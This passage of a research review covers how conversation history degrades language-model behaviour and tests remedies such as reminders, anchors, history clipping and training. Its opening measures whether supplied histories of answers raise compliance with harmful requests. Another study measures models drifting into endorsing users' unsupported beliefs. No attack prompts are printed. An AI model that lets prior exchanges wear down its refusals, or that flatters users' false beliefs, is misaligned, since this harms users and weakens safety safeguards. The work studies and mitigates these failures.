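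Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested whether any history of helpfulness has this effect. They gave four models earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered either harmless or harmful requests. Another model had written the answers. They then measured compliance with new harmful requests and fitted the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

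where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples make the model more likely to refuse.

The estimate of β₂ was −.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, so roughly doubling the number of harmless examples lowered the odds of compliance by 12% to 13%. OLMo-3.1-32B showed no clear effect, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a very small one in the opposite direction. A record of ordinary helpfulness therefore didn't generally make these models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The user's requests varied along with the replies, so either may have lowered the odds in the first two models.

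The effect also depended on training. An early version of OLMo, trained only on example answers, complied with harmful requests more often when given a history of harmless examples. This effect was no longer detectable after the developers also trained the model on preferences between answers.

A model can also imitate the style of its supplied replies and still refuse a request. When every supplied reply began with the label "Answer:", Llama used the label in 87% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never used it in its own. A researcher who measured only style would have found that the history strongly influenced Llama's refusals, even though the model was still refusing.

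### A pilot on periodic grounding

Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied a related safety problem, in which a model gradually comes to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. For their small study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, they created nine artificial users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions, for 27 conversations in total. One condition used periodic grounding, which intervened repeatedly during the conversation, another set up a safety persona once, and the third had no intervention.

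Two models judged how far the assistant endorsed the beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. The average score was 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Periodic grounding and the one-time persona differed by 0.03 points (interval −0.20 to 0.18), so the pilot gives no evidence that repeating the intervention helped.

The researchers removed the intervention prompts before judging, but the assistant's wording still gave clues to the condition. A simple classifier identified the condition in 15 of 27 conversations, compared with about nine expected by chance, so the judges might have responded partly to style. The pilot used only nine artificial users and no human judges, so the result may not apply to real conversations. It also didn't test each intervention with each conversation history, so the lower scores could come from the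 intervention's direct effect, from better earlier replies, or from both.

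## Choosing and testing remedies

In the pilot on periodic grounding, repeating an intervention worked no better than giving it once. Whether repetition should help depends on the cause of the drift. If the prompt's direct effect has weakened, a developer can repeat or strengthen the prompt. If the model's own replies cause the drift, the developer can filter them, summarise them or start a new conversation. If the model copies its earlier replies whether they are good or bad, it may need further training, because every new conversation will give it new mistakes to copy. Researchers have tried all of these remedies, mostly without first identifying the cause.

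### Repeating the persona

The largest comparison of reminders is *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

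The researchers ran 200 conversations in each of six conditions. In four of them, they repeated the full persona description or a two-sentence reminder to follow it, either on a fixed schedule (after messages 8, 16 and 24) or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In the fifth, also triggered by drift, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its first scores and wrote a specific correction. The control group received no reminder or correction.

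| Condition | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered by drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

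Every intervention slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule and took more interventions, with a median of five short reminders or four repeats of the persona, compared with three interventions on the fixed schedules. In separate runs, giving five short reminders on a fixed schedule instead of three reduced the total decline only from about 16 points to 14.

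The specific correction did much better, but the model that wrote it was given the student's scores on the same 18 items used to measure the outcome, so it may have coached the student to do well on the questionnaire. The correction was also meant to restore the student's first scores, even if those were poor.

The software deleted each intervention after the model's next reply, so any later benefit had to come through that reply and the friend's response to it. When the intervention was the full persona, given on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points between ratings with an intervention and fell by 5.19 between ratings without one. The second figure includes a steep early fall before the first intervention, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, one reply written in character seems to have done little to keep later replies in character.

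No condition used an irrelevant message as a control, so part of the benefit may have come from the interruption itself. Each intervention interrupted a friendly chat with a message that began "System:".

### Does drift settle at a level?

*Drift No More?* argues that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower this level. In its main test, three open models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 and measured how far each model's token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. Averaged over all turns, reminders reduced the divergence by 6% for Qwen2-7B, 7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 12% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. A judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 on a five-point scale.

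The evidence for a stable level comes from a regression of each change in divergence on its current value:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t + η_t.

The estimated level, −a/b, is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. All six estimates of b were negative, which the researchers interpret as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But b would also be negative if divergence rose steadily with random fluctuations, because divergence usually returns to a more ordinary value after an unusually high one. Four of the six estimates were between −0.96 and −1.25, so close to −1 that the divergence at one turn hardly helps to predict the divergence at the next.

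Two of the estimates also conflict with the paper's account. With reminders, b was −2.44 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. According to the equation, each deviation from the level would be 1.44 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so divergence would never settle. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. Reminders did reduce average divergence in the customer test, but these regressions are weak evidence that divergence would stay bounded in a much longer conversation.

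### An anchor that changes more than drift

*ContextEcho* tested a reminder that stays in the transcript, an "anchor" of about 78 tokens made up of two user messages, each with a scripted assistant reply. The first message tells the model it is an AI without aesthetic preferences, and the second demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a command. The researchers inserted the anchor after part of a long coding session, then asked the model questions such as which programming language it liked best.

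They also tried placebos with the same four-message structure but unrelated content. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 across ten sessions, where 3 means that the model fully kept its usual assistant manner:

| Inserted text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered summaries | 2.16 |
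| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the anchor's improvement. On tasks with strict output formats, the unit-conversion placebo did about as well as the anchor. Sonnet 5 followed the format 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 89.4% with the placebo and 90.2% with the anchor.

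The rest of the improvement in manner depended on the anchor's content. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after meaningless filler and 0.93 after the real session, so it had not drifted. With the anchor, it scored 2.77. The anchor had therefore added a new manner rather than reversed drift, perhaps because text stating that the model has no preferences gives it an answer to a question about its favourite language.

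The anchor's effect lasted, with Sonnet 5 still scoring close to 3 about 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. The anchor leaves both an instruction and two replies that follow it in the transcript, so the lasting effect could come from the model rereading the instruction, imitating the replies, or both.

### Training models to copy themselves less

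Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of self-copying in models' attention. They found a diagonal pattern, in which a model writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, attended especially to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

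One experiment tried to weaken a model's habit of imitating its own earlier replies. The model chose its next action twice from the same state, once after reading a long history and once after reading only the last six rounds. If the two actions differed, the model was trained to prefer the one it had chosen with the short history, so nobody had to judge which action was better. The method assumes that a longer history leads to more imitation and usually to worse choices.

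Wan and colleagues also tested "clipping", which lets the history grow to 12 rounds, cuts it back to the latest one and repeats. The table gives average scores over eight tasks, including games, household chores and online shopping:

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped | Clipped, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
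| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | Not trained |

Training added 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama, though Llama did slightly worse after training when it read the full history. Training also reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%, but Wan and colleagues don't claim to prove that this attention causes poor performance. Clipping removes the environment's responses as well as the model's own replies, so its benefit can't be attributed to removing the replies alone.

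Early mistakes can keep affecting a model after it can no longer see them. In a maze experiment, Wan and colleagues started Qwen3-8B at a fixed position after four moves that went back and forth in a loop. When the model could see only the last six rounds, those moves soon disappeared from view, but it still reached the goal in only 3.1% of 64 attempts, compared with 32.8% with clipping. The model had probably copied the loop into its new moves before the original ones disappeared, so a filter has to remove the copies as well as the original mistake.

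Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained four small models on maths problems that arrived in pieces or contained errors that the user later corrected. Before training, a model's last reply followed the reasoning of its previous one about equally closely whether the final answer was right or wrong. For training, the researchers chose conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the whole problem in one message. They rewarded each reply by

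R = R_v + αR_s.

R_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α is a small weight. R_s is the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model assigns to the reply's tokens when given the whole problem in a single message. This "single-turn anchor" rewards the model for answering as it would have without the earlier exchanges.

Qwen2.5-7B's average score on maths, code and corrected maths problems rose from .540 to .676, and the other three models gained .10 to .13. Rewarding only correct answers achieved about 60% to 88% of these gains, depending on the model, so the anchor helped, but practice on multi-turn problems helped more. Although the training used only maths, it also improved all four models' code scores.

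After training, the models still built closely on histories that had led to correct answers, but relied less on those that had led to wrong ones. Some of this change is automatic, since a model that now answers correctly can't closely repeat faulty reasoning. No one has shown that either this training or Wan and colleagues' keeps a model to a persona or goal in its system prompt.

### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

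A reminder can work even if distance has not weakened the prompt. In the second invented example, the model's own long replies lowered adherence from .80 to .50. A forceful reminder might outweigh those replies and bring adherence back to .80. A developer might then wrongly conclude that distance had weakened the prompt.

A reminder also adds recent text, and its position may matter as well as its content. In *ContextEcho*, the same identity reminder worked slightly better in recent user messages than in the system prompt for all four Claude models tested.

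An improvement after filtering is also hard to interpret, because filtering may help just by shortening the conversation. Likewise, training on multi-turn problems may simply make a model better at those problems.

### Testing a reminder and a filter together

A two-by-two test can separate some of these explanations. The researcher records conversations up to turn 40, say, and makes four versions of each, with the system prompt and user messages unchanged:

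| | Original replies | Filtered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Inert reminder | Baseline | Filter alone |
| Real reminder | Reminder alone | Both remedies |

The inert reminder should match the real one in length, role and position, but contain no relevant instruction. For the brevity prompt, the real reminder could be "Remember to keep every reply under 50 words" and the inert one "Remember that we save each chat by date". The filtered replies should be as long as the originals, so that the filter doesn't also change how far the new reply is from the prompt. The researcher then generates and scores new replies as in the four-cell design.

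Adding a condition with no reminder shows whether the inert reminder has an effect of its own, as the placebos in *ContextEcho* did. Testing each reminder at turn 1 as well shows how much the real one improves behaviour before the model could have drifted.

The interaction between the remedies is

J = E[Y(real, filtered)] − E[Y(real, original)] − E[Y(inert, filtered)] + E[Y(inert, original)].

It measures how much the reminder's benefit changes when the researcher filters the history. These invented adherence scores illustrate three possible results:

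| | Remedies overlap | Remedies add up | Remedies depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Reminder alone | .75 | .60 | .52 |
| Filter alone | .78 | .65 | .55 |
| Both | .82 | .75 | .80 |
| Interaction J | −.21 | .00 | .23 |

When the remedies overlap, the reminder adds .25 with the original replies but only .04 once the filter has removed them. Most of its benefit came from counteracting the harmful replies, so there is little evidence that the prompt's influence had weakened independently. When the remedies add up, the reminder adds .10 with either history. This could mean that the prompt's influence had weakened too, or just that reminders always help. The test at turn 1 would show which. When the remedies depend on each other, the old replies override the reminder, but removing them isn't enough without restating the instruction.

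A negative interaction can also arise because scores have a maximum. Two remedies that would each add .30 to a score of .50 can't add .60 together. Recalculating in log-odds reduces this problem, but the interaction in the overlapping example is still negative, at −.85, so the maximum probably isn't the whole explanation. Like the prompt-history interaction, J takes a large sample to estimate.

Because the test uses only one system prompt, it can't replace the crossed design for measuring the prompt's indirect effect.

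### The cost of removing good history

Filtering can do harm when earlier replies were keeping behaviour steady. In the first invented example, the history written under the brevity prompt raised adherence by .25, and removing its short replies could reverse some of that gain. The risk is greater if the prompt has gone missing, as in Fraile Navarro's experiments, where clearing a conversation full of references to the persona would have removed the agent's main remaining guide to it.

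Removing history also removes information an agent may need, such as which places it has already searched in Wan and colleagues' household tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on these tasks with its full history and 54.5 with clipping, even though clipping raised its average over all eight tasks. Summaries carry a similar risk, as seen when the weaker models took over from stronger ones. Huang and colleagues found that deleting the whole history clearly lowered quality.

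*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* treats its neutral placeholder as a way to diagnose the effect of history, not as a correction. Using the placeholder everywhere would be risky. At the rates found in that study (50.9% of failures rescued and 14.7% of successes lost), replacing every history would be worthwhile only if more than

.147 / (.509 + .147) = 22%

of conversations would otherwise fail.

A developer can limit the harm by filtering only the conversations that a monitor flags as likely to fail. The monitor doesn't have to be very accurate, because at the same rates, filtering would help overall if more than 22% of the flagged conversations were going to fail.
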